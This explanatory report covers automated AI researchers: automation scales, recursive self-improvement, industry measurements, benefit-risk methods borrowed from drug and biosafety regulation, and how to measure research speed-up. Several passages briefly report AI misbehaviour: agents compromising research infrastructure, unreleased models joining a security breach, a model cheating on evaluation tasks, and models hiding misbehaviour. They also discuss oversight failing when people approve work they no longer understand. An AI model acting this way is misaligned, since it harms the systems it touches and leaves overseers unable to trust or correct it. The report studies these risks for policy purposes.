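# Weighing the benefits and risks of automated AI researchers

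## What an automated AI researcher is

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can choose, run and interpret AI research with limited human direction. No developer has disclosed one. In late 2026, the leading developers have research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, over many steps. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both rely on research agents to build their next models and expect to hand more of the work to them. That could bring large benefits, but it could also go badly wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international standards that would cover how developers weigh the benefits and risks.

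### What AI research consists of

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the most useful public breakdown of the work. It lists more than sixty research and development tasks that people at a leading AI company do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, took the idea from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer scientists was too vague to help. Its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list is more specific, with tasks such as watching a training run and catching faults as they appear.

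The tasks fall into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. To illustrate them, suppose a company's chatbot tends to forget instructions the user gave early in a long conversation.

Someone first has to *decide* that the problem deserves several weeks of staff time and a share of the company's chips ahead of a dozen others. A researcher suspects that the chatbot was trained on too few long conversations, and *designs* an experiment that trains two copies of a small model, identical except that one gets more long conversations. To *build* the experiment, the team writes the training code, collects the conversations and creates a test in which an early instruction matters fifty messages later. To *run* it, they start both training runs on a cluster of chips and restart whatever crashes. Next they *analyse* the results. The copy with the extra data scores higher, so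 they check whether the gap is bigger than chance would produce and whether that copy has become worse at short questions. Finally they *communicate* the finding in a write-up that recommends the extra data for the next big model. The people in charge of that model must then decide whether to accept the recommendation, and the cycle starts again.

These phases take very different amounts of time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI for an earlier project described hypotheses as quick to come up with and slow to implement. Agents that only build and run experiments can therefore take over much of the research time while contributing almost nothing to the choice of what to study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly this situation, with high-level planning making up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026)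 similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing goals.

### Assistant, intern, researcher

A coding assistant helps with one piece of the work when someone asks. For example, it might write the training script while the researcher does the rest. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots into their own files. Later systems could edit whole files, and current ones run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

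OpenAI uses the term "research intern" for a more capable system, one that can complete a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even if the work would take a skilled person several days. The company announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached this milestone. An intern in this sense could take the plan for the two small models, write the code, train both copies and report the scores, but it would not have picked the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the arrangement to an execution layer around human researchers, who decide what needs doing.

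An automated AI researcher would also decide what to work on. It would notice the forgetting, judge that it mattered more than the other open problems, choose the experiment and interpret the result. The newsletter Turing Post usefully separates what an AI system is improving from the decisions that people let it make. A system can be free to rewrite a piece of low-level code as it sees fit and still need detailed guidance on the research question, so great skill at the coding is weak evidence of how well it would handle the research question.

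There is a wide range between an intern and a researcher. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents did more than OpenAI's definition of an intern requires, but people still handled the "decide" phase.

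### The automation scale

To describe that middle ground, Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for look-ups or polishing text; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
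| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for oversight, meaning people's ability to see what research agents do, judge it, and stop or correct it. At level 3 a person has to fit the pieces together, which is hard without some idea of what the pieces are. At level 4 the person's job is to approve, and people can approve things they do not understand. Say the researcher tells an agent to find training data that stops the forgetting. Two days later the agent returns a dataset and a chart showing a higher score. The researcher notices an odd-looking run, has the agent repeat it, and accepts the result. The task counts as level 4 because the researcher supervised the work, corrected its course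 and approved it. Yet the researcher may have no idea how the agent selected the conversations, or whether the selection has side effects that the test would miss.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that the definition of "leads" does not require understanding. They argue that a record of how often people step in doesn't show whether they understand the work either, because someone can send work back when the output fails without understanding any of the code.

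The scale's makers admit other weaknesses. They call the ratings quite subjective. They also based the task list on how people do research now, and AI systems may not need to do every task on it. For example, human researchers write memos summarising their results for each other, but agents might share findings some other way. A company could in principle reach fully autonomous research without automating all of the sixty-odd tasks, because some would no longer be needed.

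### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, an outcome now called an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still.

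Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses people. The current process began with systems that do only parts of the job, which makes it harder to say whether recursive self-improvement is under way. Turing Post sets out a series of claims, each stronger than the last and requiring more evidence. The weakest is that a model has helped with AI development at all, for instance by writing a working training script. A stronger claim is that this help improves the next round of research, and a still stronger one is that the cycle can continue with nobody directing it. Only the last would be the fully autonomous form. In the partial form, the help must improve later research, but people remain involved.

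Anthropic's own usage shows how easily the two are confused. In June 2026 Anthropic reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the same term to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and said it was "starting to happen across the industry", in a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. Both statements can be true because they concern different things, but a reader who misses the difference will conclude either that the company changed its mind or that something dramatic happened in those three months.

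Anthropic's June essay treats partial and full automation as separate futures. In the first, AI development becomes substantially automated while people still set directions and judge results; Anthropic thinks its evidence points this way. In the second, AI systems build their own successors, people mostly check the work, and the pace depends on the available computing power. Anthropic considers a third possibility, that progress stalls, unlikely. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), an earlier piece by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the June essay, gives a likelihood of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. This is one well-placed person's judgement, and Clark described holding it reluctantly.

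### Where things stand

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February, and "collaborates" or does more in more than 90%. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) makes clear that the 90% includes the 26%, so Claude collaborates without leading in more than 64% of the work. Anthropic found no area of the work at level 5, where an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, test a solution and deploy it alone.

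IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, explains how the company arrived at these shares. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, on a scale whose inventors call it subjective. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that some of it is surely real, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

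METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that most of the gain comes from using AI as a research assistant, though it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of what METR found. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an industry-wide study for the research organisation RAND, concluded that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own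 successors.

OpenAI publicly aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date has not changed since the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, first gave it in October 2025, but the description of the system has. The original goal was a fully autonomous system that could conduct research. In mid-2026, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote instead that AI systems might by March 2028 do a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. They called automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder does not say whether technical difficulty or concern for society drove the change. By September OpenAI was describing a researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, which means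 getting an AI system to try to do what people intend and value. The company added that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. Assessing the 2028 target therefore requires knowing which decisions the system will make, which is no longer clear from the name alone.

### Why the decision comes before release

Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Research agents begin to speed up research and pose dangers as soon as the developer's staff use them, whereas most of the good and harm from an ordinary chatbot comes after release. Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems.

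The most important models for automated research are often unreleased. The Indian Express reports that METR attributed the speed-up at Anthropic to unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents also involved models that were not yet public, and conclude that rules that apply only at public release do not cover the risks of automated research at all.

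There is no obvious launch day that could trigger a rule. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event and will happen almost entirely out of public view. A developer makes the decision to automate many times, whenever it gives its researchers a stronger model or lets agents do something they previously could not.

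OpenAI made several such decisions in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7 it found preliminary evidence that one model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities under its Preparedness Framework. This safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities OpenAI watches for and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI then added a safeguard, a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, by allowing researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed.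 Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.

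## How benefits can be weighed against risks

A benefit-risk assessment systematically compares an activity's expected benefits with its possible harms to help people decide whether and how to proceed. Drug regulators have long used such assessments. There is no agreed method for automated AI research, and the best-known call for one came from a company that is trying to build an automated AI researcher.

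### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, 2026, called on the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for the most capable models. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the standards could cover measurement, including how much autonomous research happens inside an AI company; human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review; and incident reporting, with common severity levels.

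InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the most specific account of how the work would also cover automated AI research. It describes a shared technical basis for measuring capabilities, assessing risks, judging whether safeguards are adequate, and managing the relationship between the benefits and risks of such research.

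OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper "so that people worldwide can benefit", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. According to InfoCom, it also expects better alignment research and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. But OpenAI warned that people could in practice lose control of how AI is developed, because they could not oversee research that "they no longer understand", Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* reports. AI could then become more dangerous and less aligned, the company wrote. In this account, people could lose control without any AI system seizing it, and they would then be badly placed to notice the growing danger.

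OpenAI described a July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, as a preview of such risks. Unreleased OpenAI models took part in the breach while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI said that recursive self-improvement did not directly cause the breach.

OpenAI says that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". It also says that whether to pursue it must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

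Most of the details of that choice are still open. OpenAI gave no common unit for comparing, say, cheaper AI with a small chance of losing control. It did not say how much risk would be too much, or define "safely". The trigger for human review is just as vague. Suppose an agent picks new training data for the forgetful chatbot described earlier. Review might start when the agent changes the data for a big model, when it uses more than a certain amount of computing power, or when nobody on the team can explain its method. Very different work would be reviewed depending on which trigger was used. OpenAI also did not say who would carry out the review or whether the agent would have to stop in the meantime.

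No one would have to pass the assessment, either. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", and that national governments would decide whether to put them into law. It compared the arrangement to aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. The comparison makes the standards sound somewhat stricter than they are, because aviation authorities must approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. On a policy page from the same month, OpenAI promised to advocate common international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", a decision that a benefit-risk assessment would have to inform.

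### What drug regulators do

Many safety standards leave benefits out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general guide for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues mainly follow the safety standard because they consider protecting human life the primary aim for advanced AI. That approach makes sense for finding and reducing dangers, but a developer can't use it to judge whether the remaining danger is worth accepting. Drug regulators face that question constantly, since almost every effective drug harms some of the people who take it.

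The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organises its decision on a new drug around four topics: the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks along with any plan to manage them. For each topic, reviewers write the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions in another. They then explain their overall judgement in prose. The European Medicines Agency's assessments include an "effects table" that lists the most important good and bad effects, how large each was with and without the drug, and how strong the evidence is. Neither agency normally reduces the result to a single number. The structure makes it harder for reviewers to skip a topic and helps outsiders find the judgement that decided the outcome.

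The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab is a good example. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on evidence that it cut relapses by about two-thirds. Three months later the makers suspended sales because a few patients had developed a rare, often fatal brain infection. Investigators examined the trial patients and estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000. In June 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back on the market, but only through a programme that registers every patient and monitors them for signs of infection. The infection was still as dangerous, but reviewers could now estimate how often it happened, doctors could watch for it, and patients with few alternatives could decide whether to accept the risk.

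Parts of this carry over to AI research. The FDA compares a drug with the treatments patients already have, and automated research needs a similar baseline. If agents fix the forgetful chatbot in three days, the benefit is the weeks they saved, not the whole repair, since people would probably have fixed it eventually. It also makes sense to assess a research agent together with its safeguards, as the FDA did with natalizumab when it allowed the drug back on the market.

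The comparison with drug approval fails in some important places. A drug company runs controlled trials before the approval decision, and it tests the same drug that it will sell. AI developers keep replacing their research agents, and nobody can run a trial that gives automated researchers to only half the companies. A drug's side effects also fall mostly on patients who agreed to the risk and hoped to benefit, while automated research could harm people who never agreed to it. Regulators can protect new patients by withdrawing a harmful drug, but a fault in automated research could pass into the models that the agents help to build, and from there into later models.

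### Research that is both benefit and hazard

A closer comparison is the US review of gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to know which mutations would make the wild virus dangerous to people, so that health authorities could watch for them. To find out, they had to create a virus that might start a pandemic if it escaped. Because the benefit and the hazard came from the same result, the teams could not keep one without the other.

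In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS, and commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In its 2016 report, Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits in words. The accident figures were mostly relative, such as how much worse an escape would be with a modified strain than with an ordinary one, because data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes were too poor to support an absolute figure. Other estimates of the absolute risk differed widely. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each laboratory-year of work on virulent, transmissible flu carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory was lower by many orders of magnitude.

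The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review before funding. Reviewers had to find that a project's potential benefits justified its risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The second condition may be the most useful part of the episode, because reviewers can often judge it without knowing the absolute risk. An AI developer could apply it too. If a team can test a new training method on a small model in a sealed environment, it has little excuse for letting agents try it first on the company's strongest model. In May 2025 a presidential order paused dangerous gain-of-function work again while officials wrote a new policy.

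Discoveries in AI research can also be both useful and dangerous. For example, one that makes research agents better at finding flaws in other models may also make them better at hiding their own. But AI research differs greatly from the flu research. A modified virus stays in its freezer unless somebody makes a mistake, whereas a research agent acts, and its goals partly determine whether it causes harm. The flu researchers knew which virus they had made and could read its genes, but automated research might produce a system whose workings nobody on the staff can explain. The flu reviewers also assessed separate proposals and could withhold public money. An AI company funds its own experiments and runs them continuously, so outsiders have no natural point at which to approve or reject a proposal.

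### Rules for deciding

The common rules for weighing benefits against risks can lead to different decisions on the same facts.

The most familiar rule is to maximise expected net benefit. An assessor multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. In the simplest case, with one benefit and one kind of disaster, the formula is

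expected net benefit = B − C − (p × L)

where B is the benefit, C the cost of safeguards, p the chance of the disaster and L the size of the loss. The rule takes everything into account. It also has no ceiling, so a large enough benefit can justify any risk at all.

One approach is to set a fixed limit on risk. US aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites this figure as a model for AI. It proposes that society set a "risk tolerance", ideally expressed as probability times severity per unit of time, and that developers stay below it however profitable their models are. Because nobody can measure this risk directly, developers would track one indicator of danger, such as a model's success at hacking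 tasks that experts have linked to real attacks, and another of how well the safeguards work. When the danger indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level, or development must pause.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that government agencies in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation commonly weigh a technology's benefits when they define how much risk is acceptable. Companies then have to show that they meet the standard. The US limit on the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. The physics is the same in both countries, so the difference reflects a judgement about how much risk to tolerate.

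Britain relies more on a third rule, that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Behrens and Özcan explain that a nuclear operator must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe, and keep adding protections until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. In British practice, the operator can stop only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed, so it may have to buy a protection that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. The UK's Health and Safety Executive combines this rule with outer limits. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable whatever the benefits, and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

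Another option is a flat rule that involves no estimates. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, agreed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". They counted creating a new system of similar or greater ability as a form of self-improvement, so the rule covers an automated AI researcher that builds its successor.

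Requiring assistance makes the rule much stricter than requiring approval alone, because a manager can approve work with one click, but someone who assists has to take part in it. The rule also allows no exemptions, however large the promised benefit. Its weakness is that it provides no way to judge whether a project it permits is a good idea. It may even permit a project in which agents did all the thinking, since a person who launches a training run and signs off on the result has arguably approved and assisted.

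OpenAI's position has moved from weighing benefits against risks towards setting limits. *People must remain in control of the future*, its statement from November 30, 2026, proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to locate the thresholds. This resembles a fixed limit on risk, but it restricts a model's capability rather than the danger it poses. Two models with equal perplexity could carry very different risks if one company watches its agents closely and the other does not.

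### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer wants its agents to redesign part of the training process for its next model. If the redesign works, it produces 10 units of benefit. It might also introduce a serious fault that nobody detects, which would do 5,000 units of harm.

The break-even probability is the chance of serious harm at which expected loss equals expected benefit. For a project with an expected benefit of 10 units and a potential loss of 5,000, it is 10 divided by 5,000, or 0.2%. If the real chance of harm is 0.5%, the expected loss is 25 units and the project's net expected value is minus 15. Suppose a safeguard, such as having a second team rebuild the key results from scratch, reduces the benefit by 3 units and cuts the chance of harm to 0.1%. The expected loss then falls to 5 units, and the net expected value rises to plus 2. The safeguard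 also lowers the break-even probability to 0.14%, because only 7 units of benefit remain to offset the expected loss.

Suppose the developer could add another safeguard that costs 6 more units and cuts the chance to 0.02%.

| Option | Chance of fault | Cost of safeguards | Expected loss | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not run the project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run it with no safeguard | 0.5% | 0 | 25 | −15 |
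| Run it with one safeguard | 0.1% | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Run it with both | 0.02% | 9 | 1 | 0 |

A developer who maximises expected net benefit buys one safeguard and goes ahead. A fixed limit of, say, 0.05% would forbid that plan, and the developer would have to buy both safeguards or drop the project. ALARP also requires both, because the additional safeguard costs 6 units to prevent 4 units of expected loss, and that cost is not grossly disproportionate. With both in place, the project only breaks even, so the developer has no reason to run it. If the benefit were 100 units instead of 10, the project would have a positive expected value even with no safeguards, but the fixed limit would still forbid running it without them.

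All of this assumes that somebody knows the chance of a fault. Suppose the staff follow the agents' work closely and estimate that, without any safeguard, the chance is between 0.05% and 0.15%. The net benefit is then between plus 7.5 and plus 2.5, so the project is worth running anywhere in that range. A year later, the agents use methods that nobody on the staff can explain. The staff can now say only that the chance is between 0.01% and 2%, which puts the net benefit between plus 9.5 and minus 90. Losing that understanding may have raised the risk, because people now miss faults they would once have caught. It has certainly widened the range of estimates, which now includes the break-even point.

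The wider uncertainty can be enough to make the project not worth running. Suppose the staff spread their belief evenly across orders of magnitude, so that they think a chance between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. Their median estimate is then about 0.14%, which would give a net benefit of about plus 3, and they think it somewhat more likely than not that the project is worth running. But expected loss depends on the average of their range, which is about 0.38% and gives a net benefit of about minus 9. The result is negative because the low end of the range can add only a few units to the net benefit, while the high end can subtract ninety.

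### Objections to the weighing

If people permanently lost control over AI, no later benefit could compensate them, and it seems wrong to weigh that loss against benefits such as cheaper software. OpenAI wrote in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. But refusing to accept any chance of irreversible harm would rule out every option, including stopping, because a developer that halts its alignment research may be less prepared for a dangerous system that somebody else builds.

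A more workable reply is to set a fixed limit on irreversible harm first, and to weigh benefits against risks only among the options that stay below it. If waiting would bring better evidence, it can also be right to wait even when the expected net benefit is slightly positive, because a developer can end a pause but cannot undo a permanent loss of control. When the possible loss is extreme, the arithmetic supports much the same conclusion as the objection. If the loss in the example were 5 million units instead of 5,000, the break-even probability would be two in a million, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that a project meets that standard.

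The benefits and risks also fall on different people. In the example, suppose the company receives 8 of the 10 units of benefit and bears only 50 of the 5,000 units of loss. With no safeguard and a 0.5% chance of a fault, the company expects to gain 7.75 units while everyone else expects to lose 22.75. The company breaks even at a 16% chance of a fault, eighty times the break-even probability for society as a whole. Even with one safeguard, which brings the expected total to plus 2, the public expects to lose almost 3 units. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit", and a total of plus 2 falls far short of that standard.

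This objection holds against any assessment that reports only a total. An assessor can partly fix this by listing gains and losses separately for each group, and a government can go further by making the company liable for harm or by setting the limit itself. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as happens in other dangerous industries. The public can't opt out of what happens inside an AI company the way patients can refuse natalizumab. That is a reason to demand a higher standard than the FDA's, and to be wary of letting the company judge its own case when it has an obvious conflict of interest.

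Finally, the numbers are guesses. The dispute over flu experiments shows how far apart expert guesses can be, and AI research has even less of a record to draw on. A developer would need about 1,500 comparable projects in a row without a fault to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a fault is below 0.2%. Even that record would not include faults that nobody detected. A precise-looking figure could therefore make a reckless project look respectable.

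But a developer that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to run the project. As Campos and colleagues point out, developers who never state a risk tolerance set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, in a form that most outsiders can't interpret. The break-even probability is useful because the developer can calculate it without knowing the real risk. It shows what the developer would have to believe about the risk for the project to make sense, and other people can then ask why the developer believes that. The objection is strongest against maximising expected net benefit when plausible estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the break-even point, because the answer then depends mostly on how much weight the assessor gives each estimate.

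In that situation, the numbers may be most useful for estimating the value of learning more. With the evenly spread beliefs in the example, the developer should not run the project based on what it knows now. If an investigation could reveal the true chance of a fault before the decision, it would be worth giving up almost 4 units for it, or nearly 40% of the most the project could gain.

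## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The benefits and risks of automated AI researchers both depend on the research speed-up, which is the rate of AI research progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. A year's worth of progress takes about nine months at a speed-up of 1.3 and four months at a speed-up of 3. At the higher speed-up, cheaper software and better medicines could arrive months early, but so could models that help someone build a weapon, and people working on safeguards would have a third of the time they expected.

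*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI will speed up safeguards as much as capabilities. Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, so agents have no reliable score to improve. Institutions take years to understand and respond to a new technology, however fast the research goes. Each decision could also matter more, because the next model might improve on the last by much more than new models do today.

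The speed-up is hard to measure because no leading AI developer runs a second copy of itself without AI for comparison. The nearest substitute is a trial that randomly allows or forbids AI on each task. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. By the time of a later trial, programmers had come to expect so much from AI that the trial missed some of the tasks AI would have helped with most. In February 2026 METR concluded that its new estimate of the speed-up was probably a lower bound, and that this problem would grow as AI improved.

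### Activity and task success

Developers therefore rely on indirect measures, the easiest of which to collect is activity, such as how long agents run and how much text and code they produce. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. By October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and the summer.

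None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research. An agent that spends the night retrying a broken script, for example, adds a workday to the total. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had far more computing power than in 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. The decline in researchers' requests for help from colleagues is more persuasive evidence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main help channel also declined, with no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents had evidently taken over some work that colleagues used to do.

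Measures of task success come closer to what matters. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. In its November report, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

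The time an agent saves depends on both its success rate and how long people spend checking its work. Suppose an agent attempts a series of three-hour tasks and succeeds at 46% of them. If a researcher needs half an hour to check each attempt and then redoes the failures by hand, the average task takes about 2.1 hours of the researcher's time, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, which is longer than the task would take without the agent.

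The trend may also have causes other than better agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned not to delegate tasks that agents would probably fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. The success rate also doesn't show whether people helped. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

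Cheating can make task success almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol cheated so often that its horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

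### The bottleneck formula

Even a large, well-measured speed-up on some tasks can produce a small one overall. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and agents can now do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part shrinks to 8 days, but the other 20 days remain, so the project takes 28 days and the total speed-up is about 3.6. The general formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is

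total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The share refers to time before AI arrived. A company could automate nearly all of the tasks on Epoch AI's list and gain little if the few that remained were the slow ones.

| Share accelerated (p) | Total speed-up if s = 10 | Total speed-up if s = 100 | Upper limit, however large s is |
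|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |

When p is 0.8, making agents ten times faster again hardly helps. But when agents are already very fast, automating the last 5% of the work raises the overall speedup from about 17 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that a developer could automate most of its research and see little acceleration because people still set the direction, then see dramatic acceleration after a change that barely shows up in its statistics.

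The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the work stays the same. In practice, researchers with fast agents try ideas they would once have skipped.

Computing power also limits how much AI can speed up research. Training two copies of a small model takes the same number of hours on a given set of chips, however quickly an agent wrote the code. Those hours count as part of the work that AI does not accelerate. The limit may tighten as agents improve, because they can propose experiments faster than the company can buy chips. If a team has four times as many experiments ready to run but only 1.5 times as much computing power, it can run only 1.5 times as many of the same size. Agents can ease the shortage by designing experiments that need less computing power or by choosing experiments better. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

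Nobody knows how tight this limit is. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AI systems that each surpassed the best human researchers. They argue that this debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. For example, a developer could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they achieve.

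### Tests of whole research projects

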